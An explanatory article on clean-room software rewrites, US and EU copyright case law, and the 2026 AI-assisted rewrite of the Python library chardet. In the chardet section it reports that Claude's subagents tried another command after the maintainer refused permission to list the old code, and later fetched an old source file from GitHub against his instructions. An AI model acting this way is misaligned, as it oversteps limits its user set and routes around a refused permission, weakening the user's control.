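# Clean-room rewrites by AI models that have memorized the original code

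## What is a clean-room rewrite, and what changes when an AI agent writes it?

A clean-room rewrite is a new version of a computer program, written by authors who have never seen the original's source code, the text programmers write to create a program. One team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team writes new code from that description alone. Companies have used the method since the early 1980s to replace or compete with someone else's software. It works because copyright law forbids copying a program's code but lets anyone write a different program that does the same job.

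For most of that time the method was slow and expensive. The law firm Reed Smith says a rigorous clean room took months or years of engineering, plus legal oversight, and that accepting the owner's licence terms was typically cheaper. AI coding agents have removed much of that cost. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, wrote that agents can do a version of the job in hours. But developers train the language models inside these agents on enormous amounts of public code, which may include the program being rewritten. A human programmer who had studied that program's code could not join the second team.

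### What copyright protects in a program

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea or method, but not the idea or method itself. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, excludes ideas, facts, procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* adds algorithms and formulas to the list. Congress had software in mind when it wrote this rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976. The House committee's report, which Digital Law Online reproduces, mentions a worry that copyright in programs might extend to the programmer's methods as well as to the "writing", and presents section 102(b) as the answer.

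*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) explains that a copyright owner who sues for copying has to prove access and substantial similarity. Access means that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original, for instance because it was online. Substantial similarity means that the new work takes enough protected expression from the original to infringe, and the tests for it are vague and differ between courts. Producing a work without copying, called independent creation, is lawful even when the result closely resembles an existing work. A derivative work is one based on an existing work, such as a translation or a modified version, and the owner of the existing work has the right to control it.

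Open-source licences give permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, lets anyone reuse, change and sell the code as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay with it. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL or LGPL, requires people who distribute a modified version to release it on the same terms. Someone who writes an independent program needs no permission, so the old licence does not apply to the new code. A successful rewrite can therefore move a library from a copyleft licence to a permissive one. The maintainer of the Python library chardet said he had done this in March 2026, over its original author's objection.

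### The IBM PC clones

The best-known clean-room rewrites reproduced the behavior of the IBM Personal Computer's BIOS, a small program, stored on a chip, that connects the machine's hardware to its software. IBM launched the PC in August 1981 and built it almost entirely from parts that anyone could buy. The BIOS was the main exception. A rival computer could run all of the PC's software only if its own BIOS behaved the same way.

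IBM had printed its BIOS code in its PC Technical Reference manual, as the OS/2 Museum's *The IBM PC BIOS and Intel ISIS-II* mentions, so anybody might have read it. Rod Canion, a co-founder of the computer maker Compaq, recalled in the Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion* that a few companies copied from the manual and that lawsuits shut them down. Compaq's lawyers told him that a person who had even glanced at the listing could taint the whole project.

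So Compaq divided the work. One man read IBM's code, figured out what it did and wrote a functional specification. A second man, who had never seen the code, used that specification to write Compaq's version from scratch. Canion says in PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*, a documentary on the personal computer industry, that the specification had to be exact and that getting it exact took a great deal of trial and error. According to the documentary, the job took 15 senior programmers several months and cost $1 million, whereas Canion told the podcast that Compaq "had two software people". He may have been counting only the man who wrote the specification and the man who wrote the new code.

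The documentary also acts out how a company chose its second team. A Silicon Valley attorney asks a programmer whether he has ever disassembled, decompiled or otherwise reverse engineered any IBM equipment, and warns him that the company may fire him if his answers prove inaccurate. The attorney also sends away the presenter, who has been playing the specification writer and is "contaminated" from examining the chip.

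Phoenix Technologies, a software company that sold a BIOS to other clone makers from 1984, went further. Its engineers read IBM's listing and wrote specifications for a single programmer, who had worked with a Texas Instruments processor but not with the Intel chips in the IBM PC. He had not seen IBM's code or picked up the habits of people who programmed Intel chips. Phoenix kept a record of everything that passed between the engineers and the programmer. It also bought a $2 million insurance policy against copyright suits to reassure its customers.

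### The procedure today

Lawyers usually call the two groups the "dirty team" and the "clean team", but "specification team" and "implementation team" describe more plainly what each group does. IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023) outlines a modern version of the procedure that puts a third role, the monitor, between the two teams.

The specification team sends its description to the monitor, who checks it for anything that belongs to the original's owner. The monitor marks any such material and returns the document for revision until none remains. The implementation team receives the specification only after it passes this check. The implementation team can send questions directly to the specification team, with a copy to the monitor, but the monitor must inspect every answer in the same way. When the new program is finished, the monitor may compare it with the original. If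 protected material got past the inspections, the company may have to take the developers who received it off the project or, in a bad case, start again with a new implementation team.

Much of the work is record-keeping. IPWatchdog recommends that the company name every member of each team, log who enters each room and when, collect regular activity reports, and list the documents each team relied on. The company should also list its software tools, because a tool can leave traces in the new program that look like copying but aren't. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, gives similar advice for trade secrets in its *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), and also recommends signed assurances and, in some cases, questionnaires about each person's past exposure. With these records, the company can show a judge or jury how the new code was written instead of just asserting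 that nobody copied. The records are less useful against other kinds of claims. Reed Smith points out that a rewrite that avoids copyright liability can still infringe a patent or rest on a stolen trade secret.

### What may pass between the teams

A small invented example gives an idea of what the monitor has to look for. Suppose the old program contains this Python function, which turns a piece of text into a date:

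```python
def parse_date(text):
    # people type all sorts of nonsense here
    bits = text.replace("/", "-").split("-")
    if len(bits) != 3:
        return None
    y, m, d = [int(b) for b in bits]
    if y < 69:
        y += 2000
    elif y < 100:
        y += 1900
    return date(y, m, d)
```

The specification can describe everything the function does. The function accepts a year, month and day in that order, separated by hyphens or slashes, so "26/3/5" gives 5 March 2026. If the text does not have exactly three parts, the function returns nothing. Years from 0 to 68 fall in the 2000s and years from 69 to 99 in the 1900s. A part that is not a whole number causes an error, as does a date that does not exist, such as 30 February.

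The specification should leave out the comment about nonsense and the variable name `bits`, because both are the author's own choices and the function would work just as well without them. The number 69 was also an arbitrary choice, but the implementation team has to know it, because a replacement that put the boundary elsewhere would read some dates differently.

The order of the steps is harder to classify. The author first changes slashes into hyphens and then splits the text at the hyphens. One could call that a method, which copyright does not protect, or part of the way this author wrote the function. A careful monitor would remove it anyway, because the implementation team does not need it. They might search the text for three groups of digits instead. They might also choose the same two steps independently, because there are only a few sensible ways to write ten lines of code. Programmers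 have far more choice in how they divide a large program into files and functions and arrange its data, so a resemblance at that level is harder to explain as coincidence.

### How a coding agent works

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, which for a coding model includes a great deal of source code. At each step of training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a passage. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the piece that actually follows more probable. Training repeats this adjustment an enormous number of times.

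In Cohen's notation, a training algorithm, Train, takes a dataset *D* and returns a model *p*. Given a prompt *x*, the model produces an output *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *x*). The user supplies *x* and receives *y* but never handles *D*. However, a work in *D* can leave traces in the model's weights, sometimes strong enough for the model to reproduce a passage or follow it closely. Researchers call this memorization.

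The context window is separate from the weights. It is the text the model can read as it writes: the user's instructions, any files supplied, and the model's own output so far. Each new session starts with a new context window. Ordinary use adds text to the window but doesn't change the weights.

A coding agent is a language model plus software that carries out the model's commands. After the user describes a task, the model outputs a command, perhaps to open a file or run a test. The software runs the command and adds the result to the context window. The model then outputs its next command based on everything in the window. This cycle can run for hundreds of steps as the agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and fixes its mistakes.

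### Two routes for the old code

Old code can reach a coding agent through the context window or through training. It enters the context window when the agent reads the original during its work, which can happen if someone left the old files in the project folder, a copy of the old library is installed on the same machine, or the agent looked it up on the web. It reaches the agent through training if the model's developer included the original in the training data months earlier.

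A careful user can close the first route by starting a fresh session in an empty folder, supplying only the specification, and cutting off the network. This is much the same precaution as the locked room. One session can also study the original and write the specification while another writes the code, and Reed Smith asks whether agents could fill both roles. If the user keeps the two sessions apart, the second session's context window contains nothing of the original beyond what the specification describes.

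Both sessions, however, run on the same weights, so whatever the model retains of the original from training is available to the second session even if the folder is empty. Compaq would have had a similar problem if it had hired a programmer for the clean side who had studied IBM's manual years before, and had only made sure that he didn't bring the manual with him. Compaq could have asked the programmer whether he had read the manual, but outsiders often cannot establish what a commercial model's training data contained. Willison thought it very likely that chardet was in the training data of Claude, the model that rewrote it, but said there was no way to confirm this.

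Suppose an agent rewrites the date function in an empty folder with only the specification, and the original was in its model's training data. A boundary at 69 in the new code wouldn't be evidence of memorization, because the specification requires it. But if the code also contains a list called `bits` and a comment about the nonsense people type, memorization is the likely explanation, because nothing in the specification would lead to either. Most real output would probably be harder to judge. For example, the code might split the text at hyphens because the model followed the original, or because many programmers do it that way.

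In its one paragraph on AI tools, the Sedona Conference's commentary on trade secrets suggests that such tools could lower the risk of contamination, assuming nobody trained them on the protected information. That assumption is reasonable for trade secrets, since their owners take care to keep them out of public view. But anyone can download open-source code, and developers routinely train coding models on it, so the assumption will usually be false for a well-known library. Even in a fresh session with an empty folder, the model may have memorized the program it is supposed never to have seen. Whether that can still count as a clean room depends first on the legal purpose of the procedure.

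## Does copyright law require a clean room?

Copyright law does not require a clean room. It forbids copying protected expression, and no provision of the US Copyright Act mentions clean rooms. A company can write an independent program without setting up two teams, and having two teams does not rule out copying. Copying is hard to prove directly, so copyright owners usually ask the court to infer it from access and substantial similarity. The clean-room procedure matters because its records give the defendant evidence against that inference.

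A judge or jury decides how much those records are worth. The Sedona Conference warns that following all of its recommendations doesn't guarantee an effective clean room, and that a company can have an effective one without following them all. It adds that a clean room can help refute a claim of independent development. In the best-known court case about a clean-room rewrite, the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the separation had failed, and the company that did the rewrite still won.

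### How Altai replaced its tainted program

Computer Associates sold CA-SCHEDULER, a program that decided when an IBM mainframe should run each job. One component, ADAPTER, translated the scheduler's requests for whichever IBM operating system the customer used. Altai's rival scheduler worked with only one of those systems. In January 1984 Claude Arney, a programmer who had worked on ADAPTER, left Computer Associates to help Altai support a second system. He took ADAPTER's source code with him, in breach of his employment agreements, and used it to write a similar component called OSCAR. About 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER.

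Nobody else at Altai knew this until Computer Associates sued in August 1988, but the company was still liable. Altai conceded that this version, OSCAR 3.4, infringed, and dropped its appeal against an award of $364,444. It also began rewriting the program.

Pratt (1991), the trial judge in *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc.*, described how Altai rewrote OSCAR 3.4. James Williams, who had hired Arney, asked him which sections he had copied but did not look at the ADAPTER code himself. On a lawyer's advice, Williams then shut Arney out of the project and locked up the code. He gave the work to Altai's eight other programmers, none of whom had helped to develop OSCAR. They could not see OSCAR 3.4 or talk to Arney. Williams gave them a short description of each service that Altai's scheduler needed from the operating system and told them to write code to obtain it. He based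 these descriptions mainly on the scheduler itself. The rewrite took about six work-months and produced OSCAR 3.5.

The weak point of this clean room was that Williams wrote the descriptions after going through the copied sections with Arney. Computer Associates argued that those conversations had given him access to ADAPTER. Pratt called the question of access difficult and assumed, without deciding, that Altai had access. He found that Altai's employees had made a good-faith effort not to use the old code, but wrote that he had to look "not so much to the rewriting process, itself, but to the result", and went on to compare the programs.

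### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

The rewrite had removed the copied lines, so Computer Associates argued that OSCAR 3.5 still had the same structure as ADAPTER. In the appeal decision, *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, Walker (1992) agreed that copyright can cover a program's structure as well as its text, because otherwise a plagiarist could avoid liability by making trivial changes. The difficulty was deciding how much of the structure copyright protects.

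In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), another appeals court had treated a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. The program in that case managed a dental laboratory, and the court protected its detailed structure because there are many ways to write such a program. Under this rule, a rewrite that kept the original's design could infringe even if every line was new. Walker rejected the rule because a program contains many smaller programs, each with its own idea. He proposed a three-step test instead.

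The test begins with abstraction, in which the court describes the original program at several levels of generality, starting with the code and ending with its overall purpose. This roughly reverses the order in which a programmer designs a program.

Filtration comes next. At each level, the court sets aside whatever copyright does not protect:

- Ideas.
- Anything that efficiency dictates. If a task has only one or two practical solutions, an owner who could control those solutions would control the task itself. Lawyers say that the idea and its expression have merged.
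- Anything that outside circumstances dictate, such as the hardware, the other programs that this one has to work with, the needs of the customers' industry, or standard programming practice.
- Material in the public domain.

In the last step, comparison, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of the remaining expression and how important the copied part is to the original program as a whole.

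The date function from the previous section shows how little this filtering may leave. A court would probably filter out the boundary at 69 because compatibility requires it, and splitting the text at hyphens because it is one of the few practical methods. The comment about nonsense would remain, but even if a rewrite contained the same comment, it might be too small a part of a large library to count as infringement.

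Pratt had reached his decision in a similar way, although he filtered the new program. Walker preferred to filter the original, because a court that concentrates on the new program might overlook a small borrowing that was vital to the old one. The difference did not affect the outcome. Pratt had found the following:

| Level | Similarity between ADAPTER and OSCAR 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Code | Virtually no identical lines |
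| Parameter lists (the information that parts of the program exchange) and macros (single instructions that start a series of operations) | A few resembled protected parts of ADAPTER. The others were in the public domain or the program's function required them |
| Services requested from the operating system | They overlapped, but the operating system and the scheduler determined which services were needed |
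| Organizational charts | Similar, but simple and obvious to anyone who knew how the programs worked |

Walker accepted these findings. OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe because the few protected lists and macros contributed too little to the whole program.

### Did the separation or the filtering decide the case?

The filtering and comparison decided the case. Both courts assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER, so neither ruling depended on whether the clean room had worked. In a later *Memorandum and Order*, Pratt again gave the lack of substantial similarity as the reason for the ruling.

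But the separation probably helped Altai produce a program that could pass the test. Randall Davis, an MIT computer scientist whom Pratt appointed as the court's expert, pointed out that a program is both a text and a set of behaviors. Someone who only watches a program run can tell almost nothing about how its text is arranged. Altai's programmers knew what services the new code had to obtain but had not seen how Arney's code obtained them, so they were unlikely to write the same lines. If they had consulted OSCAR 3.4 while they worked, more of it might have ended up in the new version.

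Computer Associates and its supporters objected that companies would stop investing in program design if competitors could reuse so much of it. Walker conceded that they had a point but replied that copyright rewards creativity rather than effort as such, relying on the Supreme Court's decision a year earlier in *Feist v. Rural Telephone*. On this reasoning, the owner of a software library has no copyright claim merely because an AI agent reproduced years of work in an afternoon.

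Several other federal appeals courts have since adopted Walker's test, sometimes with changes. The test leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what to filter out, and Walker admitted that the limits of protection for program structure were "not completely clear".

After a rehearing, the appeals court sent Computer Associates' trade-secret claim against Altai back to the trial court. OSCAR 3.5 contained none of Computer Associates' protected expression, but it might still contain the company's trade secrets, and Altai had written it knowing what Arney had done. Trade secrets are rarely a concern with open-source code, but they would be for anyone rewriting a leaked commercial program.

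### A clean room as an experiment

In *NEC v. Intel*, a clean room served as evidence about a program written outside it. Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode in its 8086 and 8088 chips. Microcode is the set of low-level instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out each command. NEC admitted that it had access to Intel's microcode, and the engineer who wrote NEC's version had disassembled Intel's, translating the machine code into a form he could read. So NEC could not claim to have developed its own microcode in a clean room.

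The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel saw the errors shared by the two microcodes and the speed of NEC's work as signs of copying. NEC attributed the similarities to the hardware. A processor that runs the same instructions as Intel's and has a similar internal design may leave the programmer few choices in how to write the microcode.

To support this argument, NEC presented a third microcode at the trial. According to Tech Monitor, an engineer wrote it after receiving the hardware but neither company's microcode. NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Judge William Gray found the experiment compelling. The engineer could not have copied code he had never seen, so any similarities to Intel's microcode probably came from the task or the hardware. The similarities between NEC's microcode and Intel's could have the same cause.

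The experiment also gave NEC a way to prove that the hardware constrained how the code could be written. NEC had argued that Intel could not own a copyright in code that the hardware largely dictated. Gray (1989), in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, answered that such constraints matter in deciding infringement, and that the accused company has to prove them. A company defending a rewrite could commission a similar control. A feature shared by the original, the rewrite and the control probably comes from the task, but the company still has to explain any feature that only the original and the rewrite share.

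One control cannot settle every such question, since a different engineer might have made different choices. A control is also useful only if its author has not seen the original. A second run of the same AI model would not qualify if the model had memorized the original, because memorization could make both the control and the rewrite resemble it.

Gray ruled that NEC had not infringed, but NEC would have won even without that ruling. According to Brock (1989), in *Current Cases*, Gray also found that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by allowing the distribution of almost three million chips, about 10.6% of the total, without the copyright notice the law then required. *NEC v. Intel* is also a trial court's decision, which other courts need not follow. Still, Gray ruled for a company whose programmer had studied the original, partly because someone outside the company had shown which similarities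 were hard to avoid.

### Copying the original during development

Even if a finished program contains nothing from the original, its developers may have copied the original while writing it. Disassembling a program, for example, involves making copies of it. In the United States, the developers can argue that this copying was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

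The Ninth Circuit accepted a fair use defence in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console but did not know what the console required of a game. Its engineers disassembled three Sega games, worked out the requirements and described them in a manual, which Accolade used to make its own games compatible. The trial judge had ruled against Accolade, partly on the ground that it could have worked in a clean room. The Ninth Circuit replied that a clean room would not have avoided the copying, because someone would still have had to disassemble the games to write the specification. It held that disassembly is fair use when a developer has a legitimate reason to study a program's unprotected parts and no other way to access them.

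In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the Ninth Circuit went further, finding fair use even though Connectix had not kept the engineers who studied Sony's BIOS apart from the work on its replacement. Connectix sold software that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. While developing it, its engineers repeatedly copied and ran Sony's BIOS and disassembled parts of it, but the BIOS Connectix sold contained none of Sony's code. Sony argued that the engineers had made more copies than they needed. The court said that it did not want to supervise engineering methods in such detail, and that Sony's rule would often force engineers to choose the less efficient method.

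Atari lost a similar argument in *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992) because of how it obtained the code. Nintendo's console would run a game only if the cartridge contained a chip with a particular program. Atari's engineers tried to work out the program from the chip and failed. Atari's lawyer then got a copy of the source code from the Copyright Office by falsely claiming that Atari was being sued over the program and needed the copy for its defence. The Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed that studying a program to learn its ideas can be fair use, but only for someone with an authorized copy.

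Atari wrote its version in a different programming language for a different processor, so its individual instructions differed from Nintendo's. But it also reproduced parts of Nintendo's program that were not needed to unlock the console, which the court saw as evidence of copying. The ruling came before trial and upheld an order that stopped Atari from using the program until then. Even if Atari had handed a specification to a separate team, that team's clean records would not have changed how the company got the source code.

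Someone rewriting an open-source library will seldom need to argue that reading it was fair use, because the licence already lets anyone download and study the code. The dispute is more likely to be about what the new version contains.

### Derivative works and interfaces

A new program might do the same job as an old one and work with all the same software. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this kind of compatibility does not by itself make a program a derivative work. Rimini provided support for Oracle's business software and wrote files that worked only with that software. The trial court had held that these files were derivative works even if they contained none of Oracle's code. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because a derivative work has to incorporate protected expression from the original, either its text or something less literal, such as protected structure.

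A compatible rewrite usually has to copy the original's interface, meaning the names and formats through which other programs use it. If a library has a function called `parse_date`, its replacement needs a function with the same name, or programs that call it will stop working. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court considered about 11,500 lines of this kind of code, which Google had copied from the Java platform for Android. Google had written its own code to carry out the functions. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright protects interfaces, and held that Google's copying was fair use.

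The decision helps people who write compatible replacements but does not guarantee they will win. The Court ruled for Google partly because the company had used the interface to build something new for smartphones. A rewrite that competes directly with the original library would have a weaker argument on that point, although a court might find that much of a small library's interface is functional and therefore not protected by copyright.

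### The position in Europe

European Union law does not require a clean room either, but it has more specific rules about studying software. Under the 1991 Software Directive, copyright does not protect the ideas and principles behind a program or its interfaces. Anyone with the right to use a program may work out those ideas by observing, studying and testing it while running it, and a contract cannot take this right away. By contrast, *Federal Reverse Engineering Rights* (2004) notes that a software company in the United States could still use licence terms to forbid reverse engineering.

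The Directive is stricter about decompilation, the translation of machine code back into something like source code. A lawful user may decompile a program without permission if they need information to make an independently created program work with others. The information must not be readily available elsewhere, and the user may decompile only the necessary parts. The user may not use what they learn to develop a program that is substantially similar in its expression.

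The EU's Court of Justice applied the Directive in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). SAS sold software for analyzing data, and its customers wrote their own programs in the SAS language. World Programming built a competing system that could run those programs. World Programming had studied how a licensed copy of the SAS software behaved but had not seen the source code. The Court held that copyright in a program does not cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files.

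The Court also warned that if World Programming had obtained the source code for the language or the file format and used it to create similar elements in its own system, this could have been partial copying. The Court did not make separation a condition of lawful rewriting, but if the developer had seen the code, it would have had to look more closely at how the similar parts came about.

### What a court would ask about any rewrite

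Whatever procedure a developer followed, a court would ask whether the new program's author copied protected expression from the original and, if so, whether enough of it remains in the new program to infringe. A developer who made copies during development, as Accolade and Connectix did, may have to justify those copies separately.

A clean room mainly helps a developer rebut a claim of copying, because its records can show independent creation. If the records are poor or missing, the developer can still win by showing that the similarities between the programs are unprotected or trivial. Altai won on that basis, although the courts assumed it had access to the original code.

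A developer who uses an AI agent could make the same argument about the finished code. To show that no copying occurred at all, the developer would also have to account for what the model learned in training.

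## What happened when an AI agent rewrote chardet?

In March 2026, Dan Blanchard, the maintainer of the Python library chardet, released a new version that Anthropic's model Claude had written in five days, and changed the licence from the LGPL to the MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who created chardet, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Blanchard had to account both for what Claude had learned about the old code and for what he knew about it himself.

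Blanchard later published the session transcripts and a commentary, *Everything Claude Saw*. In it, he lists each time Claude read the old code and measures how similar the two programs are. He is a party to the dispute and chose which tests to run, but readers can check his log against the transcripts.

### Why Blanchard replaced the old version

chardet guesses which encoding a piece of text uses. Computers store text as numbers called bytes, and an encoding is a table that matches bytes to characters. The byte 233 means "é" in a common Western European encoding and "й" in a common Russian one, so a program that guesses wrong will display nonsense. People download chardet more than 130 million times a month.

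Pilgrim wrote the first version in 2006 by translating Mozilla's detector from C++ into Python. He withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Blanchard took over the following year. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library that comes with Python, but the LGPL ruled it out. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard writing in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could, but couldn't because the original code was under the LGPL.

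Blanchard also had technical reasons for a rewrite. Version 6.0.0, which he released on 22 February 2026, identified 88% of his test files correctly, compared with 65% for version 5.2.0. But its speed fell from 55 files per second to 11, because each new language added more detectors that had to examine every byte.

Blanchard used Claude partly because he maintains chardet in his spare time and expected a rewrite by hand to take months. He also knew that people would doubt the independence of any code he wrote himself, because he had worked on the old version for more than a decade.

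### How he set up the rewrite

Blanchard began by listing requirements on his phone. The new library had to keep chardet's name and public interface, detect encodings accurately, run fast, and not be based on any GPL or LGPL code. In a reply to Pilgrim, which Willison quotes, Blanchard said he had used a brainstorming add-on for Claude to turn this list into a design document. Claude wrote the code, and Blanchard reviewed and tested it.

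The work started in an empty repository, or project folder. Blanchard told Claude not to use LGPL or GPL code and not to look at the existing chardet code. He also configured Claude Code, the software that runs Claude as a coding agent, to pre-approve only commands for Git, a tool that records the history of a program's files. Despite these precautions, Claude could still reach the internet, and Git itself can download a repository.

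Blanchard calls the arrangement an approximation of a clean room. He acted as the specification team and Claude as the implementation team, but both had some prior exposure to the old program. Claude had also helped with the design document, so the two roles were not fully separate.

### What Claude read during the rewrite

On the first day, 25 February, Claude started a subagent, a helper session that carries out part of a task. The subagent tried to list the files in Blanchard's copy of the old chardet. He refused permission and interrupted the session. The subagent tried again with a different command, and Blanchard blocked that too. He then moved the new project to a folder farther from the old code, and Claude stopped looking for it this way.

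Claude did read several old source files over the next few sessions:

| Date | Files | Who prompted the reading | What Claude took from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py`, a list of encodings and their properties | Blanchard | The grouping of encodings by era, such as modern web encodings |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py`, used to prepare statistical data | Blanchard | Which encodings go with which languages, and which characters to substitute when an encoding lacks one |
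| 26 February | `__init__.py` from versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Claude, after Blanchard asked for a comparison with old versions | The names and types of function parameters |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` from version 6.0.0 | Claude's subagents | A confidence threshold of 0.20, a table for renaming encodings, default settings and the names of public attributes |

In his opening summary, Blanchard mentions three sessions in which subagents read old code despite his instructions. The log lists five sessions, and in three of them he had told Claude which files to read.

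Blanchard was comfortable sharing those files because he had written them. According to the project's history, he made every change to `charsets.py` and `create_language_model.py`, and 14 of the 17 changes to `languages.py`. The other three corrected typos or added type annotations. An author can release his own work under a new licence, so his reason holds for these files. He also told Claude to use the data in `languages.py` without copying its code.

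Blanchard had asked Claude to make the new version accept the same optional parameters as version 6.0.0, but had not asked it to read the old source. On 27 February, Claude's subagents fetched `universaldetector.py` from the project's GitHub repository and read all 567 lines. Blanchard admits that this was the kind of exposure he had been trying to avoid, because the file contains design features from Mozilla's detector, such as the way it passes text to individual detectors and compares their confidence.

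In his defence, Blanchard points out that Git attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him, 32 to Pilgrim and 25 to other contributors. But these counts come from `git blame`, which credits each line to the last person who changed it. If Blanchard had renamed a variable in a line Pilgrim wrote, Git would credit the line to Blanchard. The counts also can't show who designed the file.

The timing helps Blanchard more, because Claude had finished the detection engine two days before the subagents opened `universaldetector.py`, so the file could not have shaped the engine through the context window. This argument does not cover the data files, which Claude read the same day it finished the engine. He adds that no session opened the files containing the old detectors, their state machines or their frequency tables. Claude did search the old language models, but only for encoding names.

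The log also shows that Blanchard's first account to Pilgrim was inaccurate. In early March, Blanchard wrote that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". Willison soon noticed that the published plan for the rewrite referred to `charsets.py`. The repository may have been empty at the start, but Claude could get old files from elsewhere, and Blanchard sometimes told it to do so.

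### What Claude already knew

To find out what Claude Opus 4.6 remembered from training, Blanchard asked it to describe chardet's architecture in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. He then checked the answer against version 5.2.0, the latest release when Anthropic trained the model.

Claude could describe the old design in detail. It explained that chardet uses a state machine for each of several encodings to check whether the bytes form valid text. Each state machine relies on one table that sorts all possible bytes into classes and another that gives the next state for each combination of current state and byte class.

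Claude illustrated this with the two bytes C4 and E3, written in hexadecimal:

- In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, C4 begins a two-byte character, but E3 cannot be its second byte. The state machine reports an error and chardet rules out UTF-8.
- In GB2312, a Chinese encoding, the two bytes form the character 你, so GB2312 remains possible.
- In Shift_JIS, a Japanese encoding, C4 is a complete character and E3 can begin another one, so Shift_JIS also remains possible.

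chardet then has to choose between the Chinese and Japanese encodings by comparing how often the characters appear with how often they appear in typical text. Claude described this step too.

The description also contained mistakes. Claude got the detectors' class hierarchy wrong, left out three detectors, and gave the wrong formula for calculating confidence in UTF-8. It also invented the names `ME_ONE`, `ME_TWO` and `ME_THREE` for states that have only numbers in the real code.

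Blanchard concluded that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but did not have a reliable copy of the source code. His test doesn't establish the second claim, because he asked for a description, and a model that misremembers a class hierarchy might still reproduce a particular function if given its first few lines. The test also can't show where Claude's knowledge came from, since Claude could have learned part of the design from documentation or from the Mozilla research paper behind the design. Still, Claude clearly knew a good deal about the old program's structure, which copyright can protect.

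### How the new architecture differs

The old chardet ran dozens of objects called probers. Each prober checked for one encoding or a group of encodings, updating a confidence score as it read the text byte by byte. The program chose the prober with the highest score. Version 7.0.0 instead puts the text through 12 stages. Each stage either identifies the encoding or passes a shorter list of candidates to the next.

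| Task | Version 6.0.0 | Version 7.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting UTF-8 | State machine with a confidence estimate | Direct check that the bytes fall in valid ranges |
| Detecting Chinese, Japanese and Korean encodings | State machines and tables of character frequencies | Python's own decoder rejects invalid text, and statistics on pairs of bytes rank the remaining candidates |
| Scoring encodings that use one byte per character | Sorts pairs of characters into four levels of likelihood | Compares pairs of bytes with frequency tables on a continuous scale |
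| Separating similar encodings | Fixed rules, with a special system for Hebrew | Tables of the bytes that differ between the encodings |
| Size, without generated data | About 10,600 lines of Python | About 4,000 lines of Python |

These differences go well beyond renaming or rearranging the old code. A court applying the *Altai* test would compare the programs' structure as well as their individual lines, and Blanchard's description suggests it would find little shared structure in the detection engine.

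Blanchard also compared chardet with Google's Compact Encoding Detector, the detector in IBM's ICU library, and chardetng, which Henri Sivonen wrote for Firefox. All of them eliminate encodings that cannot fit the bytes and then score the rest statistically. He argues that version 7.0.0 shares these techniques with the old chardet because the task leads programmers to them.

NEC made a similar argument with its third microcode, although Blanchard's comparison is less controlled. ICU's detector draws on the same Mozilla paper as chardet, and Sivonen worked at Mozilla but did not reuse the old detector's code. Blanchard may not need the comparison, because general techniques of this kind are methods, which copyright does not protect.

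### The similarity figures

Blanchard ran two plagiarism detectors, JPlag and Copydetect, on successive versions of chardet and also compared version 1.0 with version 7.0.0. JPlag ignores formatting and variable names, while Copydetect gives a score for each file. Some of the results were:

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
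| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

JPlag's averages can be misleading. Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have an average similarity of only 3.30%, yet Blanchard says that 6.0.0 kept the old detection code and was still a derivative work. The average fell because he had added a lot of other material. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated data, so its average similarity of 0.04% to version 7.0.0 means little, and the maximum of 1.30% is more informative.

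JPlag found three matches between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, and Blanchard shows all of them. One consists of import statements that load unrelated modules. Another is the usual Python code for setting up the command-line tool. The third pairs a list of language codes with an unrelated series of variable assignments.

Copydetect's 59.21% match is weak evidence of copying because it comes from a three-line file that starts the command-line tool, and most Python packages with such a tool have a similar file. The 10% overlap between `universaldetector.py` and its replacement, `detector.py`, is more interesting. Some of it is the public interface, which Blanchard kept on purpose. Both files also count null bytes to detect certain encodings and contain a table that matches encodings with close equivalents, such as `euc-kr` with `CP949`.

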